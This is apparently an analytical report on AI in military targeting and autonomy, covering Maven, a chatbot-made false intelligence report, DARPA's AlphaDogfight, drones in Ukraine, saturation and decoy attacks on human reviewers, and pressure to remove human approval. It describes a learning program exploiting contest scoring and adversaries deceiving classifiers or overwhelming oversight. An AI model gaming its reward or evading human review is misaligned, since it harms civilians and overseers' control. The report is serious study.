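The most detailed published finding is legal. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that the US had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was, and considered this worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*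 notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The duty to verify is the same whether a commander receives the unchecked record through software or on paper.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Bloomberg reported in September, as relayed in 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, that the command had added new open sources of data to track where civilians are, made dozens of adjustments to Maven, and set AI to check additional data on what a building is used for. Palantir also built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work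 told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

A machine check can reduce the reviewers' workload in the earlier illustration. Suppose it flags 80 percent of the wrong targets and 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 targets, it would flag about 58. Ten reviewers who looked only at those could spend more than 100 minutes on each, and about 2 wrong targets a day would get through instead of 7.

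But no person would look at those two, and the gain depends on the check using information that the record lacks. Software that compared the Minab record only with the database it came from would have found nothing wrong. The new open sources are therefore probably more important than the number of adjustments. Another risk is that staff will again expect the software to catch more than it can. Some defense officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another such strike remains high, according to 72news.ru.

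### A false report about a Chinese ship

Faster analysis can also pass errors to people who do not know that a machine was involved. On September 18, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* has the fullest account of CNN's story. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

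The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. This probably made the error more dangerous, because officials trusted the format and treated the report like any other. The people planning the interception were now responsible for checking the chatbot's work, but nobody had told them.

The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) relays that four sources said the military had moved toward intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the boarding off.

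CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account of the incident therefore rests on anonymous sources, though several of them agree on its outline.

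Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, found it believable. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

A late check could still stop the boarding, because a boarding takes time to prepare and aircraft can turn back. This gave the planners one advantage over the reviewers of the Minab strike.

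### Early Maven strikes in Somalia and Syria

Single incidents cannot show whether faster targeting makes strikes more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines this question in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017 (the date is from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*). Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and he found no evidence for its advocates' claim that it made targeting more accurate.

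The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so Shabibi cannot compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not and has to work from the date it arrived. At about the same time, in 2017, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have raised civilian harm without any new software. The study is a reasonable answer to the claim that Maven has been shown to protect civilians, but it cannot establish that Maven caused the increase in harm.

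Its most specific case is a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that all three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

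The software found vehicles, as it was built to do, but detecting the vehicle sooner did not show who was inside. Someone still had to work that out. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review.

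## How a force's own tactics change

A unit's tactics change when a person or program finds a different way to fight and others adopt it. Faster software alone may not change them. Programs have found tactics in simulation by trying enormous numbers of moves and keeping those that win. Units at war experiment and copy one another. Planners design tactics on paper and test them in exercises. A simulation gives exact scores, but only for the world its programmers built. Combat shows whether a tactic works against a real enemy, but under conditions that nobody controls. Until their tactics are used in war, planners can only predict how well they will work.

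### A head-on attack learned in simulation

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range, and the winner then fought an experienced F-16 pilot. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat the pilot 5–0. The pilot never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

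The program, Falco, used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and comes to favor the actions that earn more. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that it trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other programs. Falco would turn toward its opponent at once, fly straight at it while firing, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid shooting from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on attacks.

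The contest's scoring helps explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the program that came second. A fighter damaged its opponent by keeping it within one degree of its own nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d)/2,500

Suppose two fighters approach each other at a constant speed and one aims perfectly from 3,000 feet. By the time they are d feet apart, the total damage it has done is proportional to (3,000 − d)².

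| Attacker breaks off at | Share of the damage from a pass down to 500 feet |
|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 16% |
| 1,500 feet | 36% |
| 1,000 feet | 64% |
| 500 feet | 100% |

Under the rules Pope and colleagues describe, a fighter lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet, but the rules did not penalize collisions. More than a third of the damage comes when the aircraft are between 1,000 and 500 feet apart, so a program that maximized its score had good reason to keep going when a human pilot would turn away.

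Their own program shows the effect of rewards more directly. One of its components learned to get behind the opponent, and they penalized it for coming too close. Two others learned to shoot. These had no such penalty and were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organizers' account of the contest, that rewards added to guide learning often encourage unintended behavior.

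The program's tactic exploited Banger's training habits as well as the scoring. He pointed out that the training rules would not apply in a war, but that following them had made him reluctant to fly so close or take such a shot. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him.

But the 500-foot rule also has a use in combat. As the Center for Public Integrity explains, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. A program can learn to avoid debris only if the simulation includes it.

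### Real sensors and the price of a lost aircraft

Falco always knew exactly where its opponent was. At 2,000 feet, the edge of its one-degree cone was only 35 feet from the center line, so a sensor that was off by one degree could have made Falco miss. Pope and colleagues found that much smaller errors affected their program. Its outputs changed by about one part in a million when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. These differences, repeated 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss until the team trained the program on rounded numbers.

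The Air Force moved from simulation to flight with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while people are aboard. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The crews began with defensive maneuvers and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight* noted that the Air Force and DARPA did not disclose who won.

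These flights showed that a learning program could safely fly a real jet near another one, but they did not test Falco's attack. In the simulation, a pass that ended at 2,000 feet would have done only 16 percent of the damage.

The X-62A's software also received the opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, and did not have to work out the opponent's position from its own sensors, according to Search (2025) in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. Search, an Air Force test pilot, lists what can go wrong with real sensors. A warning receiver can report a threat that doesn't exist, an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against a sky of similar brightness, and a radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds.

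In April 2026 the X-62A flew with a real sensor, an infrared pod that tracked a T-38 training jet. The software used the pod's data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes this as a move from simulated target data to live data from onboard sensors. This move answers part of Search's criticism, but flying into position for an intercept is easier than holding an opponent within one degree during a head-on pass, and The Aviationist does not report how hard the T-38's pilot tried to escape. The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

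DARPA and the Air Force have also begun flying standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit that lets a pilot in the cockpit switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) wants the program to lead to pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft beyond visual range. The program manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in the confusion of war. Pilots have already flown with a simpler kind of teaming. In October 2025, an F-22 fighter pilot commanded an MQ-20 jet drone from a tablet in the cockpit, according to the drone's maker, General Atomics.

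Fear of loss is partly a matter of price. Suppose a head-on attack raises the chance of destroying the enemy by g and the chance of losing one's own aircraft by x, compared with a more cautious attack. If one's own aircraft is worth L times as much as the enemy's, the head-on attack is worth making only if

g > xL

With invented values of 0.3 for g and 0.2 for x, L must be below 1.5. An air force that counts its pilot's life will usually set L far higher than that, while a cheap drone might have an L of 0.1. The same attack can therefore be reckless for a crewed fighter but sensible for the drone beside it. Falco had no reason to treat the two differently, because no pilot's life was at risk in the simulation.

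Engineers can also forbid a tactic that a program has learned. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 in which software enforced safety limits on the X-62A with a human pilot in the loop. The limits held at all 14 test points, even when the pilot tried to break them. A force could use similar limits to set how close its aircraft may fly, whatever their software had learned.

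A supervising pilot could do little during the attack. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft go from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in 1.4 seconds, so the pilot would have to approve the attack before it began.

### How jamming moves the decision in Ukraine

Small drones in Ukraine have pushed the human decision earlier for a different reason. Operators mostly fly them by watching video from the drone's camera, which requires a continuous radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) describes this link as the drones' critical weakness. Jamming, distance or terrain can cut it, and most drones then drift off course or fall. A drone diving toward a target behind trees may lose its link just when the operator most needs it.

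With terminal guidance, a person is still in the loop because the operator marks the target in the video, but the drone no longer needs the link after that. Its software finds the marked object in each new image and steers to keep it in the center.

But the operator has to choose from farther away. The next table is for a hypothetical drone flying at 30 metres per second and a 6-metre truck seen from the side. The drone's camera shows a 90-degree view 640 pixels wide.

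| Distance at which the operator commits | Time to impact | Length of the truck in the video |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 s | 64 pixels |
| 100 m | 3 s | 19 pixels |
| 300 m | 10 s | 6 pixels |
| 500 m | 17 s | 4 pixels |

If jamming forces the operator to commit at 500 metres, the truck appears only four pixels long in the image. The operator may know from an earlier reconnaissance flight that it carries ammunition, but could not tell this from the picture. A zoom lens would help. Unless the link came back, nobody could react to anything that changed in the remaining 17 seconds, such as a civilian car pulling up beside the truck. By contrast, an operator who steers the drone by hand can turn it away until the last second or so.

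Supporters of terminal guidance claim large gains. In a March 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of almost seven.

The gain may not always be so large. If the software can lock on to only half of the targets that operators mark, the hit rate can't exceed 50 percent, however well the drone steers. Units may also save their better drones for clearer targets, in which case the two hit rates are for different tasks. Jamming that cuts the operator's controls usually cuts the video as well. The operator may then not see what the drone hit, if anything, so somebody has to send another drone to check.

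Units may still adopt the technology even if they share these doubts. A simple attack drone costs as little as $400, according to a Cipher Brief opinion piece on Ukraine. At a 15 percent hit rate, each hit costs about $2,700 in drones. If terminal guidance raised the rate only to 50 percent, a unit could pay more than $900 extra per drone and still save money. It would also save labor, since a single strike by such a drone typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

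CSIS is less clear about how far autonomy has gone beyond this. It writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Cipher Brief considers full autonomy rare and says that most systems use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance.

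Targets without people on board are one exception. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to detect and destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. In the earlier cost model, K is low if the target really is a drone. If many drones arrived at once, many approvals would come late.

### How units copy what works

The software that connects Ukraine's drones also grew out of what units needed. CSIS traces Delta, the country's battlefield management system, to a digital map that volunteers began in 2016 so that soldiers in the Donbas could see what was in front of them. Developers later added functions as the war required, such as telling friendly drones from enemy ones and keeping drone flights from interfering with one another. Russian military writers named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is now building its own version, called Svod. Russian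 drone units also use Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed. Russia has effectively shelved a 20-year-old top-down project to connect its forces.

Units copy tactics they can see working. They quickly come to trust a tactic when they see video of a burning vehicle. A misidentified target is less likely to become known, particularly if the video cut out before impact. A tactic that often hits the wrong target might therefore spread almost as fast as one that doesn't.

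Losses also drive changes in tactics. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect them, but it would lengthen the control link, and the drone would have to do more on its own if the link failed.

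### Robots that hold a position

Ukrainian forces have begun to replace some infantry with armed ground robots. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025 such robots held frontline positions for 45 days in a row. People controlled them from a safe distance and reloaded them every 48 hours. Ukrainian officials called this a first in modern warfare.

The claim comes from the side that used the robots, and the article does not say how many there were or how often Russian troops attacked them. At one reload every two days, the robots needed about 22 reloads over the period. If soldiers carried the ammunition forward, they were exposed on each trip. The robots also depended on a radio link, as most drones do, so a jammer might have opened a gap in the line without destroying any of them.

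Robots appeal to an army whose frontline units, by The Cipher Brief's account, have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength. A robot can also give its operator more time to decide, because a delay that could kill a soldier in a trench may lose only the machine. In the earlier cost model, this makes missing a hostile target less harmful relative to a wrongful engagement, which strengthens the case for requiring consent. The advantage shrinks if other soldiers depend on the robot to hold the position. Attackers on foot also approach slowly. At 1.5 metres per second, they take more than three minutes to cross 300 metres, far longer than a ship has to respond to any missile.

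### One person and many machines

All this still takes a lot of people. A force that wants many drones without many operators needs each operator to direct several at once.

The best-known field evidence comes from a DARPA program on robot swarms in cities. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's "swarm commander," who directed a mix of air and ground robots during the program's final exercise at a US Army urban training site. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components and frequently put it above the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots on real-world missions.

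The conclusion fits a commander who gives tasks to groups of robots and lets the software divide the work. It applies less to one who has to judge each target, because someone who is already often overloaded in an exercise has little attention left for an identification that looks wrong.

A queueing model shows how quickly individual decisions pile up. Suppose each robot requests approval at random times, on average once every 20 minutes, and the supervisor takes exactly 10 seconds to answer each request.

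| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor looks at a request |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 2 s |
| 60 | 50% | 5 s |
| 90 | 75% | 15 s |
| 110 | 92% | 55 s |

With 120 robots, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and the backlog tends to keep growing. With 90, the average wait equals the longest the captain of the USS Mason said he had to decide. Requests also tend to come in bursts, when a group of robots meets a group of enemies, so real waits would often be longer. A commander can shorten the queue by giving one approval for several targets, authorizing some engagements in advance or using fewer robots.

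More recent tests have involved faster and more complex aircraft, but fewer of them. The F-22 pilot in 2025 directed one drone. DARPA plans to expand its F-16 tests to several aircraft at a time. Forces may learn more about combat from these tests than from the swarm exercise, since a fighter pilot has to do more than supervise robots. But the tests do not yet show that one pilot can direct a large team.

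### Mosaic warfare

American planners have designed a way of fighting based on this division of labor. DARPA called it mosaic warfare because it builds a force from many small pieces, crewed and uncrewed, that commanders can combine in different ways. The related term decision-centric warfare describes the aim of making better and faster decisions than the enemy while making the enemy's decisions harder.

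The force pairs human command with machine control. A commander might ask to blind a coastal radar for 20 minutes. Software checks which units are in range, what they carry and which can communicate, then proposes combinations, such as a decoy, a jammer and a drone with a warhead. The commander chooses one or asks for others, and the software sends out the tasks.

Splitting a force into smaller units creates many more possible combinations. Ten units can form 120 groups of three, and 30 units can form 4,060. This gives the enemy more to prepare for, but the commander also has to consider more options, so the idea depends on software to sort them. The Air Force's DASH experiments tested software for part of this planning.

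The evidence for the whole concept comes mainly from wargames. In a 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Clark, Patt and Schramm wrote that teams with such a force could carry out more actions at the same time than teams with a traditional one. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) describes wargames about uncrewed wingmen in which players often used the wingmen as decoys and jammers, and in other roles where the enemy was likely to destroy them. The players thus reached the conclusion that follows from a low L without using a program to learn it.

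Such games show how people would use the machines. They are weak evidence that the machines would work, because the software doesn't exist yet and the games' designers have to assume how well it would perform.

Communications are the most serious problem. If a group needs three radio links and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, all three hold 73 percent of the time. If it needs eight, all of them hold 43 percent of the time. The same jamming that cuts off single drones in Ukraine could break up a mosaic force. Designers can give each unit orders for what to do when it loses contact, but a commander then has to make more decisions in advance and gets less of the flexibility that justified the concept.

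CSIS makes a different criticism, that US forces start with grand concepts and take years to bring them to the people who fight. Its example is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, for which officials have never given one clear definition. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven the backbone of that plan, yet each service is still building its own system on top of Maven or beside it. Delta, which began as a map for soldiers, already connects many kinds of drones and sensors. It is perhaps the closest thing to a mosaic force that has fought a war. But each of its drones still needs several people, so Delta is better evidence for connecting dispersed units than for the idea that machines can take over their control.

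### Whether machine advice favors attrition

Peter Layton expects machine advice to have nearly the opposite effect to mosaic warfare, which is supposed to confuse an enemy by moving and combining forces quickly. In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the London defense think tank RUSI, he distinguishes maneuver warfare from positional warfare. Maneuver warfare tries to surprise and panic enemy commanders until they lose the will to resist. Positional warfare places forces where the enemy has to attack them at a disadvantage, and wears the enemy down.

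A planner who chooses maneuver has to judge what would frighten a particular opponent, which Layton thinks only a person can do. Software can model attrition, because it produces numbers such as vehicles destroyed and soldiers lost. He concludes that letting machines do part of the thinking will lead a team toward positional battles, and that two armies with such software may reach a stalemate neither intended.

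Layton's main examples are Ukraine and Gaza. The war in Ukraine became more positional in 2023, the year Delta spread through the Ukrainian forces. In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify people with suspected links to Hamas. He writes that reviewers often approved its recommendations after only 20 seconds. Foot soldiers came to dominate the lists because they were easier to find than more important commanders. Israel attacked 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days.

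Layton calls the link to Ukraine "conceivable, but unprovable", and it is weak. CSIS describes Delta's main functions as showing where things are and coordinating drones, which a commander could use for a surprise attack as easily as for defense. Troop shortages and the difficulty of hiding vehicles from drones could have produced the same stalemate without advice from software. Layton also credits such software with helping outnumbered Ukrainian forces stop the Russians north of Kyiv. But that battle was in early 2022, before Delta was widely adopted, and it ended in a Russian withdrawal rather than a static front.

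The Gaza example fits his argument better because it includes a mechanism. Suppose software can find a supply truck in ten minutes and a hidden command post in ten hours. If the staff score a truck as 1 point and a command post as 20, an hour of searching earns 6 points from trucks or an average of 2 from command posts, so the software will look for trucks. It will look for command posts first only if the staff score them above 60 points. A system like this favors attrition because people have undervalued the target that is hard to find. They could correct the score, but they have no formula for the value of a command post whose loss might make a whole brigade retreat.

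Ryseff cites computer strategy games as evidence that machines need not prefer static fighting. Programs beat people at these games by coordinating thousands of dispersed units toward a single goal. Falco's attacks were not static either, and they worked partly because they exploited a human pilot's trained reluctance, which the program did not have to understand. But these programs could practice against opponents without limit, and their games had clear winners. An army cannot repeatedly rehearse the collapse of an enemy's will. If a planning tool learns from records of past strikes, those records will mostly contain countable results.

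Exercises could test Layton's claim more directly than the history of either war can. Organizers could give similar staffs the same problem, let only some of them use the software, and compare how many in each group choose to attack the enemy's command instead of its troops.

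## How opponents can exploit the human step

An opponent who knows that a person must approve each shot, or has a chance to stop it, can plan an attack around that person. The simplest way is to send more objects than anyone has time to look at.

### Saturation

In the earlier worked example, a ship's crew had about 48 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile flying a little below the speed of sound. An operator who needs ten seconds to review each object can finish four in that time. If eight missiles arrive together, four go unreviewed. Under a veto rule, the ship fires at those four anyway, but under a consent rule it holds fire and they get through.

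| Arrangement against eight objects | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, one object at a time | 4 | 4 |
| Two operators who divide the objects | 8 | 0 |
| One operator who judges pairs, 10 s a pair | 8 | 0 |
| One operator who judges pairs, 15 s a pair | 6 | 2 |
| One operator, most threatening objects first | 4 | 4 |

With a second operator, the team can review all eight missiles, but not a ninth. Reviewing objects in pairs saves time, but one mistake then affects both. Sorting by threat only changes which objects go unreviewed, not how many, so it helps only if the ranking is right. The attacker also needs the missiles to arrive close together. If the eight missiles came five seconds apart, one operator could review them all, finishing the last with three seconds to spare. The faster missile in the example leaves a window of only four seconds, which is too short for even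 one review.

Saturation also endangers friendly aircraft. Suppose one of the eight objects is a friendly jet that the machine has labeled hostile, and the operator catches 60 percent of such errors. If the operator has time to review all eight objects, the chance that the ship fires at the jet is 40 percent under either rule. If the operator has time to review only four, chosen at random, the chance rises to 70 percent under a veto. It falls to 20 percent under consent, but about half of the missiles get through.

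Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, according to a US military statement quoted in Dawn's *Kuwait shoots down US jets in friendly-fire incident, US Centcom says* (2026). The arithmetic predicts such errors in a mixed attack like this one, though nobody has shown that a reviewer in Kuwait ran out of time.

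Computer security researchers call an attack on the reviewer an informational denial-of-service attack. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) defines it as generating many feints to exhaust operators' attention, reasoning and decision-making. In the mathematical model in *RADAMS* (2021), operators inspect alerts efficiently until too many arrive during one inspection, and then their efficiency falls. The threshold depends on their expertise and the type of alert. If pressure slowed the ship's operator from 10 to 13 seconds per review, only three reviews would fit into the window.

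*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) considers making some alerts less noticeable so that the operator can finish an inspection without interruption. Those alerts go uninspected by design, which a computer network can often survive but a ship may not.

Mass raids on Ukraine complicate the arithmetic. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) found that Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, generally had their lowest hit rates in the largest raids. On December 26–27, 2025, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 hit, less than 5 percent. In attacks with 100 to 200 drones, the rate had reached 40 to 50 percent.

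The comparison is not a fair test, because the largest raids often went deep into Ukraine while many smaller ones struck near the front. Shaheds also fly slowly, taking two hours to cover 300 miles, so Ukrainian defenders are more likely to run short of interceptors than of time to review targets. According to Anokhin, the large raids serve mainly to exhaust air defenses so that more expensive missiles get through. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* likewise argues that the combined effect matters more than any single hit, and notes that Russia often accepted losses of over 75 percent.

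### Decoys

Decoys make saturation cheaper. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a Gerbera, a common Russian decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, a million dollars buys 400 decoys or 16 Shaheds.

Russia planned this use of decoys in late 2022, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation. Some decoys contained only rags or foam but looked the same as armed drones on radar. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said each was "just a point on the radar" to his forces.

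Decoys have since become routine. About 40 percent of the 5,131 drones that Russia launched in December 2025 were decoys, according to Anokhin. About 63 percent of the 5,059 it launched in February 2026 were Shahed types and most of the rest were decoys, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The mix varies with the purpose of the attack. Up to 80 percent of the drones in small, targeted attacks carried out strikes, compared with 46 percent in the raid of 653 drones on December 5–6.

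If a decoy and an armed drone look alike on every available sensor, a longer review cannot separate them. The defender can only compare costs. Let p be the chance that an object is armed, D the damage it would do and I the price of an interceptor that always hits. Firing is worthwhile if

pD > I

With D at $500,000 and p at 0.6, the defender should spend up to $300,000 on each object. If more decoys lower p to 0.46, the limit falls to $230,000. A cheap interceptor drone costs far less than either limit, so a force that has enough of them can shoot at everything. Against indistinguishable decoys, these drones are therefore more useful than additional reviewers.

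An attacker can also exploit sorting by threat. Some Shaheds have carried real R-60 air-to-air missiles since late 2025, and Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that others now carry mock-ups. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said the aim was to intimidate Ukrainian aviation and distract interceptor crews, since every crew would want to destroy such an "important" target. A ranking that puts armed-looking drones first would direct reviewers to the fakes too.

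### When the machine is deceived

An opponent can also deceive a sensor or the software that interprets its data. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes how an attack on the observation or orientation stage of Boyd's cycle can produce a disastrous decision, and how people's tendency to defer to machines makes this danger worse.

Crude tricks can deceive sensors. The Associated Press found that Russian engineers sometimes attached a silver-painted foam ball to a drone to make it look larger on radar. CSIS's *Russia Conducts Largest Air Attack on Ukraine to Date* mentions reports from 2025 that Iskander ballistic missiles used new radar decoys against Patriot interceptors. Methods of deceiving software can be subtler. An image classifier learns to match patterns to labels, and some of those patterns may be details a person would ignore. Changing those details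 can change the label the classifier gives to the same object.

A person at the same display may notice nothing, because the screen shows the machine's conclusion rather than the evidence for it. Suppose a false signal fools the machine one time in five. An operator with a separate camera who catches four in five of these errors cuts the failure rate to 4 percent. An operator with only the machine's display leaves it at 20 percent, because agreeing with the machine adds no new evidence. In the earlier cost model, c falls to zero. A human veto is then worse than no human, because the person stops only correct shots.

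Operators can notice a deception and still be harmed by it. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) describes an experiment in which 30 pilots in a flight simulator received false alerts from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Twenty-seven felt that the attack had at least some impact. Some pilots climbed above their planned altitude or turned to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Pilots could also switch TCAS to a lower mode, which would stop some or all of the false alerts but weaken their last defense against a real collision. An air-defense crew that turned off a system it no longer trusted would likewise weaken its defense against a real attack.

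Weapons that nobody supervises can be deceived too. The first Gerans, Russia's version of the Shahed, followed programmed routes and had no link to an operator who might notice a false satellite signal leading them off course. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* relays a Ukrainian official's claim that jamming and false signals neutralized nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Russia responded with better antennas. An antenna with four elements can resist interference from three sources, and by the end of 2025 some Gerans carried 16 elements.

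### Rules an enemy can learn

Pre-delegation removes the reviewer from the last few seconds, but it gives the enemy a fixed rule to study. Under the invented doctrine statement from earlier, a ship fires automatically at low-flying objects faster than 250 metres per second within 20 km. An enemy who knew this could send a missile at 240 metres per second. It would take only 2.5 seconds longer than a missile at 250 to get from 20 km to 5 km from the ship, and the crew would have to engage it by hand.

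The enemy could also meet the conditions for firing on purpose, using a cheap drone to draw out expensive interceptors or reveal where the launchers are. Near a port or beneath an air route, the enemy might want the defender to fire because a stray interceptor or falling wreckage can hurt civilians. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but the defender must still take precautions even if the enemy breaks that rule.

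There seems to be no well-documented case of an enemy deliberately triggering automatic fire to harm civilians, but debris is a real danger. Dawn reports that debris slightly injured two workers at a Kuwaiti refinery on the day of the F-15 shootdowns.

Russia has tried to learn how Ukraine's defenses behave. In November 2023, a Geran drone flew with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail. CSIS reports that Ukrainian analysts thought the modem transmitted the drone's position, so that operators could infer the location of air defenses from where the signal stopped and route later drones around them. Some decoys carry cameras for the same purpose.

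Software is especially easy to exploit if it treats an enemy's choices as random. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research center, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A machine that makes this mistake would treat an enemy's change of position as random and fail to counter the new plan behind it.

The usual countermeasure is to keep the conditions for automatic fire secret and vary them. Suppose a crew can use automatic fire on only one of two approaches. An enemy that learns which one will always take the other. If the crew chooses between them by coin toss before each watch, the enemy will pick the approach without automatic fire only half the time, even if it knows about the coin toss.

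But a force has to test every version of the rule. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 versions. If each needs 100 simulated raids, the force has to run 24,300 instead of 100. It could test a few versions thoroughly and switch among them, but the enemy would then have only those few to learn.

Variation also makes it harder for a crew to predict what its own weapon will do. Such confusion contributed to one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. Friendly pilots also need to know which return routes are safe on a given night, and each person who knows the rule could leak it.

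### The race to remove the human

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls a human review step a safeguard, but also a structural disadvantage against an enemy without one. CNAS (2021) warns that competitive pressure could make handing control to machines seem necessary, even if that meant losing control over escalation and how a war ends.

A simple game illustrates this pressure. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep a person in their engagements. The invented numbers give A's result, then B's, relative to the outcome when both keep the person.

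| | B keeps the person | B removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the person | 0, 0 | −4, +2 |
| A removes the person | +2, −4 | −3, −3 |

A does better by removing its person whether B keeps its own (+2 instead of 0) or removes it (−3 instead of −4). The same is true for B, so both remove the person and end up at −3, although both would have had 0 if they had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

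The −3 stands for a 3 percent chance that the two sides' machines misread each other and start a fight, scored as −100 for each side. If the chance were 5 percent, the result would be −5, and a side whose rival had removed the person would do better to keep its own person and accept −4. Game theorists call this situation chicken. Each side wants to be the first to remove the person, visibly and irrevocably, so that the other holds back. Better evidence that automated forces are dangerous might therefore end one kind of race but start a race to commit first.

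Restraint is easier if the rivals face the same choice every year. Suppose each values next year's result at 90 percent of this year's, and both would permanently remove the person from the decision once either discovered that the other had cheated. With the numbers in the table, a rival gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden for at least nine years. But a force can easily hide that it has removed an approval step, because doing so may take only a change of setting.

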